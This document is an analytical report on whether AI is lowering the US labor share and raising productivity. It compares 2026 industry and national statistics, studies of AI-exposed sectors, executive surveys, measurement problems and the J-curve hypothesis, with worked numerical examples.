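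The labor share can be more informative than wages because it may decline while wages are still rising, as in the table with nine machines per worker. It can fall even when investment keeps up well enough for wages to grow forever. When machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 12 percent and output by 18 percent, so the labor share approaches zero. (Korinek and Suh state that it approaches one in such cases, but their own growth rates imply that it approaches zero.) A formal test for an approaching growth explosion uses the capital share, which is the rest of national income.

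### The American labor share since 1929

Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income that production in the country generates, including profits, rent and interest. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929, when the share was 49.5 percent, in which workers received less than half.

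The labor share was 52.7 percent in the same quarter by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses. That was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use in their scenarios is higher still. The figures differ partly because some measures count part of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

Most of the decline happened before generative AI. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees' share peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and was already down to 51.7 percent in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. About three-quarters of the drop from the peak to 49.6 percent had therefore happened by then. Nor has the decline since 2022 been unusually fast:

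| Period | Employees' share of income | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | 58.4% to 56.6% | −0.1 points |
| 2000–2006 | 56.6% to 53.4% | −0.5 points |
| 2008–2012 | 55.3% to 52.3% | −0.8 points |
| 2020–2022 | 54.6% to 51.7% | −1.5 points |
| 2022 to third quarter of 2026 | 51.7% to 49.6% | −0.5 points |

Revisions could also move the latest figure, 49.6 percent, back above half. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis lowered its estimate for 2024 from 51.9 to 51.4 percent. An upward revision of the same size would raise the latest figure to 50.1 percent.

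Economists have proposed several other causes for the long decline. Companies moved labor-intensive production abroad, and unions lost members and bargaining power. Machines and software became cheaper, which encouraged firms to use them instead of workers. Business also shifted toward large companies that earn high profits with relatively few employees. That shift can lower the labor share even if every company keeps paying workers the same share of its income. Suppose half of the economy's income comes from firms that pay workers 70 percent of their income, and half from firms that pay workers 40 percent. The labor share is 55 percent. If the second group's share of the economy's income grows to 60 percent, the labor share falls to 52 percent.

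AI could lower labor's share of income before it replaces any workers, if spending on data centers enriches chipmakers that pay out little of their income in wages. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that profits reached a record share of the economy.

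Lower pay in exposed occupations has probably contributed little to the fall in the labor share since 2022. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of national income. Even if AI caused all of that loss, it would explain only about a twentieth of the fall.

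## Productivity in the industries that use AI most

If AI raises output per hour, the gain should be visible in some industries before it is visible nationally, because firms have adopted AI unevenly. If AI adds 2 percentage points to annual productivity growth in industries that produce a tenth of national output, and nothing elsewhere, national productivity growth rises by only 0.2 points, too little to stand out. Figures for single industries are noisier than national ones, but economists can compare many industries and check whether productivity growth has risen more in those that use AI more.

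### How much an industry adds to national growth

An industry's contribution to national productivity growth depends on its size:

contribution = weight of the industry × growth of its output per hour

In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Davis looked at the three sectors most exposed to AI: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Since the beginning of 2024, their output per hour has grown by 3.7 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the American economy. Davis reports that the three sectors account for 16 percent of hours worked and 40 percent of productivity gains.

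These numbers seem not to fit together. If the weights are shares of hours, the three sectors contribute less than a third of the gains. Davis probably used shares of output instead. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), the three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, and that weight gives almost the reported figure:

| Weight of the three sectors | Their contribution | Contribution of the rest | Their share of the gains |
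|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (hours) | 0.59 points | 1.43 points | 29% |
| 25% (output) | 0.93 points | 1.28 points | 42% |

Output is a better weight than hours because an hour of work produces more in some industries than in others. Suppose an exposed industry uses 20 of an economy's 100 hours of work and produces $100 an hour, while the other industries produce $50 an hour. Total output is $6,000. If output per hour in the exposed industry rises by 3 percent, it produces $60 more, which is 1 percent of the total. Multiplying the 3 percent by the industry's one-third share of output gives the correct 1 percent, while multiplying it by the industry's one-fifth share of hours gives only 0.6 percent.

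The formula leaves out workers who change industries, so OECD's *Industry contributions to aggregate labour productivity growth* adds two terms for shifts in hours between industries. These terms could become important if AI reduces the number of workers an industry needs. Suppose the exposed industry produces 25 percent more per hour but can't sell any more than before, so it needs only 16 hours. If the displaced workers move to the other industries, total output rises 3.3 percent, to $6,200. The exposed industry contributes a third of 25 percent, or 8.3 points, but the shift of workers into less productive jobs subtracts 5 points. Very large gains in the industries that use AI can therefore coincide with modest national growth.

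### Recent gains in information, finance and professional services

Several analyses from 2026 find that AI-intensive industries have pulled ahead. Human Resources Director reports calculations by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research, who found that output per worker in the same three sectors has grown by about 5 percent a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2 percent between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy it sped up only from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. With output weights, the three sectors account for about two-thirds of the speedup:

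(0.25 × 2.8) ÷ (0.25 × 2.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 65%

Morgan Stanley economists compared narrower industry categories and found that the quarter of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points of productivity growth in 2025, up from 0.7 points the year before (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker*). Employment followed similar trends in more and less exposed industries, so the difference in productivity growth came mainly from output.

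Output per worker has grown fastest in the information sector, which includes software publishers, telecommunications companies and data centers. It rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector's output per worker was growing fast long before generative AI. Since 2010 it has grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent in the whole economy. Both recent rates are about 1.8 times those averages, so in proportion to its past growth, the information sector has sped up no more than the economy as a whole.

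Some of the sector's growth may also come from making AI instead of using it. In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI services with a few thousand employees raises the sector's output per worker even if no other software firm has become more efficient. AI can transform the economy only if its customers also become more productive.

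### Why studies of the same industries disagree

Davis found that American industries with greater exposure to AI had significantly faster productivity growth. Three other studies cast doubt on how much of the recent pickup in productivity growth AI can explain: *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City; *Understanding AI and Productivity* by the economist Chad Syverson (2026), for the Economic Innovation Group; and *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

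| Study | Period | Measure of AI | Outcome | Link with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Since early 2024 | Tasks AI could do | Productivity growth | Significant |
| Çakır Melek and Miller, first test | Late 2023 to mid-2025 | Share of firms using AI | Productivity growth | Significant |
| Çakır Melek and Miller, second test | Recent years compared with 2010–2019 | Share of firms using AI | Change in contribution, weighted by output | Very weak |
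| Syverson | 2019–2025 compared with 2007–2019 | Share of firms using AI, weighted by employment | Change in contribution, weighted by hours | Positive, but possibly due to chance |
| CSIS | After 2022, productivity only to 2024 | Six measures of exposure | Speedup in productivity, slowdown in hours | None |

The studies that find a clear link compare how fast industries are growing. The others ask how much industries' growth, or their contribution to national growth, has changed. In the first test by Çakır Melek and Miller, industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher grew about 2 points a year faster, and AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth. In the second test it accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how much contributions had changed. An invented example shows how both results can hold:

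| | Software | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | High | Low |
| Share of output | 5% | 10% |
| Growth before AI | 6% | 0% |
| Growth now | 7% | 1.5% |
| Change in growth | +1 point | +1.5 points |
| Change in contribution | +0.05 points | +0.15 points |

Software is growing much faster, as it would if AI were raising productivity, but it was already growing faster before AI. Manufacturing has also added more to the national pickup. In the actual data, too, manufacturing's contribution has risen more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers report using AI. In a test of current growth alone, a trend that predates AI can look like an effect of AI. A test of contributions can miss a real effect, because a small industry can't contribute much even if AI has transformed it.

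Syverson also studied changes in contributions, but from 2019 to 2025, and ChatGPT was available for only about half of that period. If AI added 1 point to an industry's growth from 2023 on, the average for the period would rise by only about half a point. The result also depends heavily on retail, where productivity sped up a lot although few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the link to AI use is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector means "treading on thin statistical ice". Weighting industries by hours rather than output also gives retail more influence, because shops employ many people for the output they produce.

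CSIS proposes a different cause, labor hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than they currently need. Suppose an insurer has enough work for 90 people in 2021 but keeps all 100, because it expects business to recover and recruiting is expensive. If it later lets ten of them go, output per worker rises by 11 percent without any new technology. CSIS found that growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had held on to the most surplus workers. This remained true when the analysis included six measures of AI exposure, none of which predicted the slowdown. One measure came from records of how people used Claude, so the null result isn't just due to outdated ratings of what AI could do.

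This is good evidence that hoarding helps explain where hours slowed. It is less direct evidence about productivity, because industries that cut hours may also have produced less. Shedding hoarded workers also can't raise productivity growth for long, since a firm can shed them only once. The information sector gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Human Resources Director calculates that between late 2022 and mid-2026 the sector's output rose by 35 percent while its employment fell by 10 percent, which left output per job about 19 percent above its earlier trend. If every lost job had belonged to a surplus worker, cutting those jobs would have raised output per job by 11 percent, leaving about 7 percent to be explained by something else.

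CSIS had industry productivity figures only to 2024. It argues that its results rule out effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by then, but even if that is right, they don't rule out such effects in 2025 or 2026. In Morgan Stanley's analysis, the contribution of the most exposed industries more than doubled in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* now covers 2025, so economists can extend the test by a year. The most informative version would compare each industry's recent growth with its own earlier trend and draw on records of actual AI use.

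### The comparison with Europe

Comparing countries is one way to separate the effects of AI from those of the American business cycle. An insurer's work is about as exposed to AI in Germany as in the United States, but people in the two countries use AI at different rates. Davis measured AI use as Claude use relative to the working-age population. At the end of 2025, American use was 3.69 times the global average, while use in the European Union was 1.85 times the average, ranging from 1.41 in Poland to 3.05 in Estonia.

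Across the EU, Davis found no correlation between a sector's exposure to AI and its recent productivity growth. But in countries that use Claude more, exposed sectors tended to do better relative to other sectors, and the United States fits this pattern. One would expect this if exposure raises productivity only where people use AI. The comparison covers few countries, though, and those that use Claude most may differ in other ways, such as having managers who reorganize work faster.

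*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that European industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, and that the relationship was about as strong as in the United States. It doesn't claim that adoption caused the faster growth. The finding doesn't contradict Davis's null result for the EU, because adoption can vary between industries with the same exposure. Bick and colleagues also report survey answers suggesting that AI saved 2.3 percent of all working hours in the United States and 1.4 percent in Europe.

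*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also finds a positive relationship, strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. In both studies, causation could be reversed, since successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI.

The EU's figures have also been erratic. Output per hour in information and communication services grew by only 0.4 percent in 2024, then by 3.7 percent in 2025. The OECD (2026) considers it too early to call this a sustained trend.

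### What executives report about their own firms

Executives can estimate what AI did at their own firm, which industry statistics can't isolate. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent that year. They also estimated how AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment, from which the economists calculated a second figure:

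implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

The executives reported a productivity gain of 1.8 percent for 2025, but the implied gain was only 0.6 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mainly reflects delays before better work brings in more revenue, and improvements in quality that revenue doesn't yet capture. The executives expected the implied gain to reach 1.8 percent in 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. But that is a forecast, and if the executives overestimated AI's benefits in 2025, they may have done so again for 2026.

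Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output. If AI lets an accounting firm serve 5 percent more clients but competition forces it to cut its fees by about 5 percent, its revenue stays the same, and the implied productivity gain is zero even though each accountant serves more clients. A firm that uses AI to charge higher prices, on the other hand, will seem more productive even if it produces no more.

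The survey responses imply that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services such as retail. The 0.4-point difference is a fifth of the 2-point gap in productivity growth that Davis found between the most exposed sectors and the rest of the economy. If the true gains were three times as large, in line with the executives' direct estimates, AI would explain about three-fifths of the gap.

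In a larger survey, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity. The median executive in the study by Baslandze and colleagues also reported no gain for 2025, and that study's positive average came from a minority of firms with sizable gains. The two surveys differ more in their forecasts. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than the gain implied for 2026 alone in the Baslandze study.

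### Measuring the output of services

The industries that use AI most are mainly services, whose output is hard to measure. A steelmaker's output can be weighed, but there is no obvious unit of legal advice. For many services, statisticians start with revenue and remove the effect of price changes:

real output = revenue ÷ price index

Measured productivity depends on which price the price index tracks. Suppose a law firm used to spend ten hours on a contract and charged $300 an hour, or $3,000. With AI it spends two hours and charges $600. The client gets the same contract, so the lawyers' true output per hour has risen fivefold. If the index tracks the price of a contract, it falls by 80 percent, measured real output stays the same, and the statistics show the fivefold gain. If it tracks the hourly rate, which hasn't changed, measured real output falls by 80 percent along with hours, and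 measured productivity doesn't change.

Software has a similar problem. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. If a program costs 20 percent more because it has become 20 percent more useful, real output has grown. Statisticians miss that growth if they treat the whole increase as inflation, but they record growth that didn't happen if they attribute an ordinary price rise to better quality.

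Quarterly figures add another source of error. Çakır Melek and Miller used data from the Chicago Fed, which measures an industry's output by its value added (what it produces minus what it buys from other firms). According to *Measuring quarterly labor productivity by industry*, quarterly estimates of value added rely partly on relationships taken from older annual statistics, because complete data aren't available for every industry. AI could change those relationships. A consulting firm with $100 million in revenue that buys $40 million of goods and services has a value added of $60 million. If it spends another $10 million on AI services and its revenue rises by $10 million, its value added is still $60 million. An estimate that assumes purchases are still 40 percent of revenue would put it at $66 million, a gain of 10 percent that would disappear once better data arrived.

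These errors can hide a real effect of AI or create a false one, and they are probably largest in the industries where economists most want to find an effect. New international accounting standards call for more detailed reporting on data, software and AI, but the OECD doesn't expect statistics that follow them to cover enough countries for broad comparisons before the early 2030s.

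## Aggregate productivity growth

American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, though only about as fast as its average since 1947. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the speedup, and revisions have repeatedly changed the figures.

### How large the speedup is

The growth rates below are Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonfarm businesses, except the 1995–2004 figure, which comes from Syverson's analysis for the Economic Innovation Group.

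| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% (first estimate: 2.1%) |

The size of the speedup in productivity growth depends on the starting point. Output per hour jumped early in the pandemic and then fell by about 1.5 percent in 2022. Syverson considers most of this rise and fall spurious. For instance, when restaurants closed, workers with low output per hour dropped out of the average. Growth measured from 2022 looks strong partly because that year was a low point. The high level in 2021 is part of the reason growth from 2021 to 2025 averaged only about 1.5 percent a year. Starting in late 2019 avoids both problems and gives 2.3 percent a year.

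Syverson puts productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year. That speedup began before ChatGPT came out and while investment in AI was still small, so AI probably didn't start it. Americans had also begun to change jobs and start businesses more often, which can raise productivity by moving workers to better firms. AI may still have helped keep growth high since then.

If growth stays at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent for ten years, output per hour ends up 7 percent higher than it otherwise would:

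(1.022 ÷ 1.015)^10 ≈ 1.07

If hours are unchanged, output per person is also 7 percent higher. This gain is valuable but tiny compared with a transformative one. The last two rows of the table use the thresholds of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (the low end, converted to output per hour) and of Cotra, with constant hours.

| Annual growth | Output per hour after ten years (start = 100) | Gain over 1.5% growth | Doubling time |
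|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 116 | – | 47 years |
| 2.2% | 124 | 7% | 32 years |
| 3% | 134 | 16% | 23 years |
| 5% | 163 | 40% | 14 years |
| 32% | 1,606 | Nearly 1,300% | 2.5 years |

Even a repeat of the internet boom would fall far short of either threshold. The dispute over recent growth is therefore about whether AI has started to have an ordinary effect on productivity, similar in size to that of computers.

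### Brynjolfsson's claim about 2025

In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the economy had kept growing with much less labor than earlier figures had suggested, which he called "the hallmark of productivity growth" (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*). He estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

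The lower job count explains only about a fifth of the difference between 2.7 and 1.4 percent. The count is lower by 403,000 jobs, about 0.25 percent of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. If total output and average hours per job stay the same, removing those jobs raises output per hour by about a quarter of a percent.

The claim also relied on strong output. Brynjolfsson cited an estimate that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, but the first official figure, released days later, was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Official productivity figures for 2025 followed in March, and Reuters reported a revision later that month.

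| Published in 2026 | 2025 average over 2024 average | Fourth quarter over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| March 24 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| November 5 | 2.3% | – |

Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 percent is close to the growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, but above every official figure for 2025 as a whole. Growth of 2.3 percent is still above the previous decade's average. However, in November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for 2024 from 3.0 to 3.2 percent, so productivity growth slowed in 2025. That is odd if AI began raising productivity growth in 2025, because fewer people used AI in 2024. The Economist cites a tracker by Bick and colleagues in which the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 31 to 41 percent in the year to November 2025.

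Immigration also complicates the figures. Each year, the bureau corrects its monthly payroll survey with unemployment insurance records. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that employers may count unauthorized immigrants in the survey but omit them from the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. If a builder has 100 workers, ten of them unauthorized, replacing the survey's 100 with the records' 90 makes output per worker seem 11 percent higher. This distorts growth only if the share of workers missing from the records changes, as it may have in 2024 and 2025.

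Immigration policy can also raise true average productivity without any new technology. If farm and construction workers with below-average output leave the country, average output per worker rises even if no remaining worker produces more.

### Slower growth in hours

CSIS takes the opposite view of the same speedup. It finds that output has grown about as fast since 2022 as it did from 2013 to 2019, while growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. During the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent a year. CSIS thinks the recent pattern looks more like the recovery after the 2008–09 recession, when firms produced more per hour mainly by using fewer hours. It attributes the slower growth in hours to firms shedding workers they had hoarded through 2021.

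Slower growth in the labor supply makes the comparison with the 1990s less decisive. In the late 1990s, productivity grew by about 3 percent a year and hours by about 2 percent, so output grew by about 5 percent. Hours grew by only 0.4 percent in 2025. At that rate, a productivity boom as strong as the one in the 1990s would raise output by only 3.4 percent a year, barely above the old norm. If lower immigration or more retirements slow the growth in hours, output growth should slow too, unless productivity growth speeds up.

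CSIS's growth accounting has a related weakness. With a labor share of 60 percent, slowing the growth of hours by 1.3 points while output growth stays the same adds about 0.8 points to TFP growth:

0.6 × 1.3 ≈ 0.8

CSIS subtracts the contribution of slower growth in hours worked from the rise in TFP growth and finds that the remainder, which it attributes to technology, is slightly negative. However, TFP is supposed to capture gains from producing the same output in fewer hours. The subtraction makes sense if firms were shedding workers who had too little to do, but not if AI or anything else had let firms do the same work with fewer people. National totals can't distinguish these two cases.

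Labor hoarding and technology have different implications for future productivity growth. If firms began 2022 with 4 percent more labor than they needed and shed the surplus over four years, annual productivity growth would be about 1 percentage point higher during that period and then return to its old rate. Productivity grew 2.4 percent in the latest year, so that drop has not appeared yet. A few more years of growth at that rate, with hours still growing slowly, would be hard to explain by labor hoarding in 2021. CSIS warns that the question matters for public finances because official budget projections have included gains from AI since February 2026. It calculates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent productivity gains prove temporary.

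### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

A factory that runs its machines for two shifts a day instead of one gets more out of the same machines, but its technology is no better. Ordinary TFP growth includes such changes. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a version that removes them:

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

Utilization is how many hours a week capital runs and how much effort workers put in. CSIS cites utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) as independent support because it grew by only 0.07 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. In August, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) showed adjusted TFP falling by 0.42 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026.

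| Annual rate | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Growth in utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| Adjusted TFP growth | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

These swings are too large to be changes in technology. Firms did not get better at production in the summer of 2025 and then lose much of that improvement by the following spring. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they have to estimate it, and any error in the estimate carries over into adjusted TFP. A four-quarter figure is therefore weak evidence, whether it is 0.07 or −0.42 percent.

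Averages over several years are more reliable. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, breaks down growth in business output per hour, which averaged 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. More capital per hour and higher utilization contributed 1.3 points, nearly twice as much as between 2005 and 2022. Adjusted TFP contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5 in that earlier period but below the 2 points of the 1996 to 2004 boom. The other half point or so came from changes in workers' skills and experience. A drop in junior hiring alone would raise that contribution, because the remaining workers would be more experienced on average.

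Li's breakdown supports CSIS's doubts about a broad technological boom. It doesn't rule out an effect from AI, though, because data centers that earn an ordinary return raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data through 2025, the model puts the chance that the economy is in a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. With data only through 1997, the model's estimates were similarly uncertain, even though the internet boom had already begun, and the estimate based on labor productivity was again higher. Economists at the time knew even less, because they had only unrevised figures.

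A simple version of such a model shows why growth of 2.4 percent is weak evidence of a fast period. Suppose growth averages 1.5 percent in slow periods and 3 percent in fast ones, and typically varies around those averages by 1.5 points from year to year. A year at 2.4 percent is only 1.1 times as likely in a fast period as in a slow one. It would raise the probability of a fast period from 50 percent to about 52 percent. Ten such years in a row would raise it to only 73 percent.

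### What revisions did to both readings

Revisions to a single quarter can be larger than the whole speedup since the 2010s, which is about 0.8 points.

| Quarter | First published growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

These are annual rates, so a 1-point revision to one quarter changes growth over the year by about a quarter of a point.

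Revisions to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual figures have been smaller, and on balance they support the optimists' case. In November, the bureau raised its estimates of output growth from 2.9 to 3.2 percent for 2024 and from 2.5 to 2.7 percent for 2025, while hours hardly changed. This weakens CSIS's claim that the gains came only from hours, but output growth is still well below the 5 percent of the late 1990s. CSIS also describes hours as falling, but the bureau's figures show them growing slowly, by 0.2 percent in the latest year.

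The revision made some parts of the economy look better, but for corporations outside finance, the bureau lowered productivity growth in 2025 from 2.9 to 2.1 percent. Most of the apparent boom in that series in the summer was gone by November. The San Francisco Fed's August figures for adjusted TFP predate the revision of GDP, so they will probably change as well.

### The productivity J-curve

According to the J-curve hypothesis, measured productivity is too low while firms reorganize around a new technology, and measured productivity growth is too high once they finish. This happens because national accounts count a new office building as investment but usually leave out a new way of organizing work.

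Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 worth of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the department around AI. Assume their redesign work is worth as much as the output lost, $1 million a year. When they finish, the ten return to claims, and all 100 employees produce 15 percent more than they did before the redesign.

| Year | Measured output | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured growth per worker | True growth per worker |
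|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 0 | $10 million | – | – |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $11.5 million | 0 | $11.5 million | +28% | +15% |

In year 2, the statistics show a 10 percent fall in productivity, although the insurer is producing as much as before if the redesign is counted as output. In year 4, they show a gain of 28 percent, almost twice the true gain.

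TFP stays overstated for longer. The insurer has built $2 million of organizational capital, which doesn't appear in its accounts. If capital of this kind normally brings in 25 percent a year, $500,000 of the extra $1.5 million is the ordinary return on that capital. Statisticians who don't know about the capital attribute the whole $1.5 million to greater efficiency.

Syverson developed the idea with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. They found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent.

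One worry about the J-curve is that it can explain any result, since supporters can attribute flat measured productivity to firms' investment and rising productivity to the returns on it. Slok of Apollo, who saw no sign of AI in the national data in February 2026, wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI. Supporters also disagree about the timing. Brynjolfsson thought the returns were beginning to appear in 2025, while Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng expects them much later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. Peng found that investment in computers slightly reduced industries' productivity growth for four years, raised it significantly only after eight, and had its largest effect, about 0.6 points, in year 12. If ChatGPT's release corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer in 1981, AI should start to raise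 productivity growth significantly around 2030 and have its largest effect around 2034.

Peng's version of the hypothesis can be tested because it includes dates. It would count against it if AI clearly raised national productivity growth in 2027, or still had no effect in 2036. Peng's version also implies that the industries that spend the most on reorganizing should gain the most, as happened with computers, even if others buy more hardware.

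The amount of uncounted investment limits how much growth the J-curve can hide:

true growth ≈ measured growth + yearly rise in uncounted investment as a share of output

Lichtenberg reports that an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of spending on AI-related intangibles in 2026. That is about 0.9 percent of a roughly $32 trillion economy. If this spending grew from almost nothing over four years and none of it appears in GDP, official figures understate annual growth by a little over 0.2 percentage points. The true understatement is probably smaller, because GDP already includes much software spending.

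The survey might also have missed a lot of intangible investment. Goldman estimates that each dollar of computer hardware once required at least $1.70 of it. At that ratio, $280 billion would correspond to only $165 billion of hardware, far less than companies are spending on AI. Either firms are slow to reorganize, as Peng believes, or much of their effort goes unreported. But even if the true amount were three times as large, growth would be understated by about 0.7 points a year. For true growth to be 5 percent when measured growth is 2.4 percent, uncounted investment would have to rise by more than $800 billion in one year. The J-curve is therefore unlikely to be hiding a transformation already under way, though it could hide an ordinary technology boom.

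### From task savings to national growth

Economists can also estimate AI's effect from the bottom up, by adding up what it saves on individual tasks:

national productivity gain ≈ share of economic activity affected × average cost saving

If AI affects a tenth of all activity and makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same resources.

The best-known estimate of this kind is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from the 2023 exposure ratings, by which about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. From two early experiments he took an average saving in labor costs of 27 percent. Since labor is only a little over half of the cost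 of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4 percent:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. He thought even this might be too high, because the estimate drew on experiments with tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The inputs have changed by different amounts since then:

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Later evidence |
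|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | Probably higher, since AI can now use software and read far longer documents |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% after ten years | AI used in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | Average productivity gains of 15–30% in workplace studies |

Adoption has departed most clearly from Acemoglu's expectations. By mid-2025, workers were already using generative AI in a larger share of working hours than the share of tasks he expected it to affect by the mid-2030s. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because an hour that involves AI may include only a few minutes of its help. Measured savings have changed less, but most of the workplace studies tested models much weaker than those of late 2026.

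The Economist used the newer inputs to estimate AI's recent contribution. The share of hours involving generative AI had risen from 4.1 to 5.7 percent since late 2024. Multiplying that 1.6-point rise by a gain of 15 to 30 percent gives about 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth. This is several times Acemoglu's yearly figure and would be a noticeable part of the speedup since the 2010s. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI saved 2.3 percent of American working hours. If those savings built up over three years, they could have added almost 0.8 points a year, as much as the entire speedup.

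Both calculations assume that people turn all the time they save into additional output, which The Economist considers almost certainly too generous. If a claims handler saves an hour a day but spends it correcting the AI's mistakes or chatting with colleagues, the insurer gets the same output from the same paid hours, so productivity does not rise. Finance executives' reports for 2025, which imply a gain of only 0.6 percent, also suggest that the assumption is too generous.

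The multiplication also stops working when savings become very large. Suppose AI saves a fraction s of the labor behind everything the economy produces, and workers use the freed hours to produce more of the same things. Output per hour then rises by:

1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1

| Labor saved | Simple multiplication | Actual gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
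| 90% | 90% | 900% |

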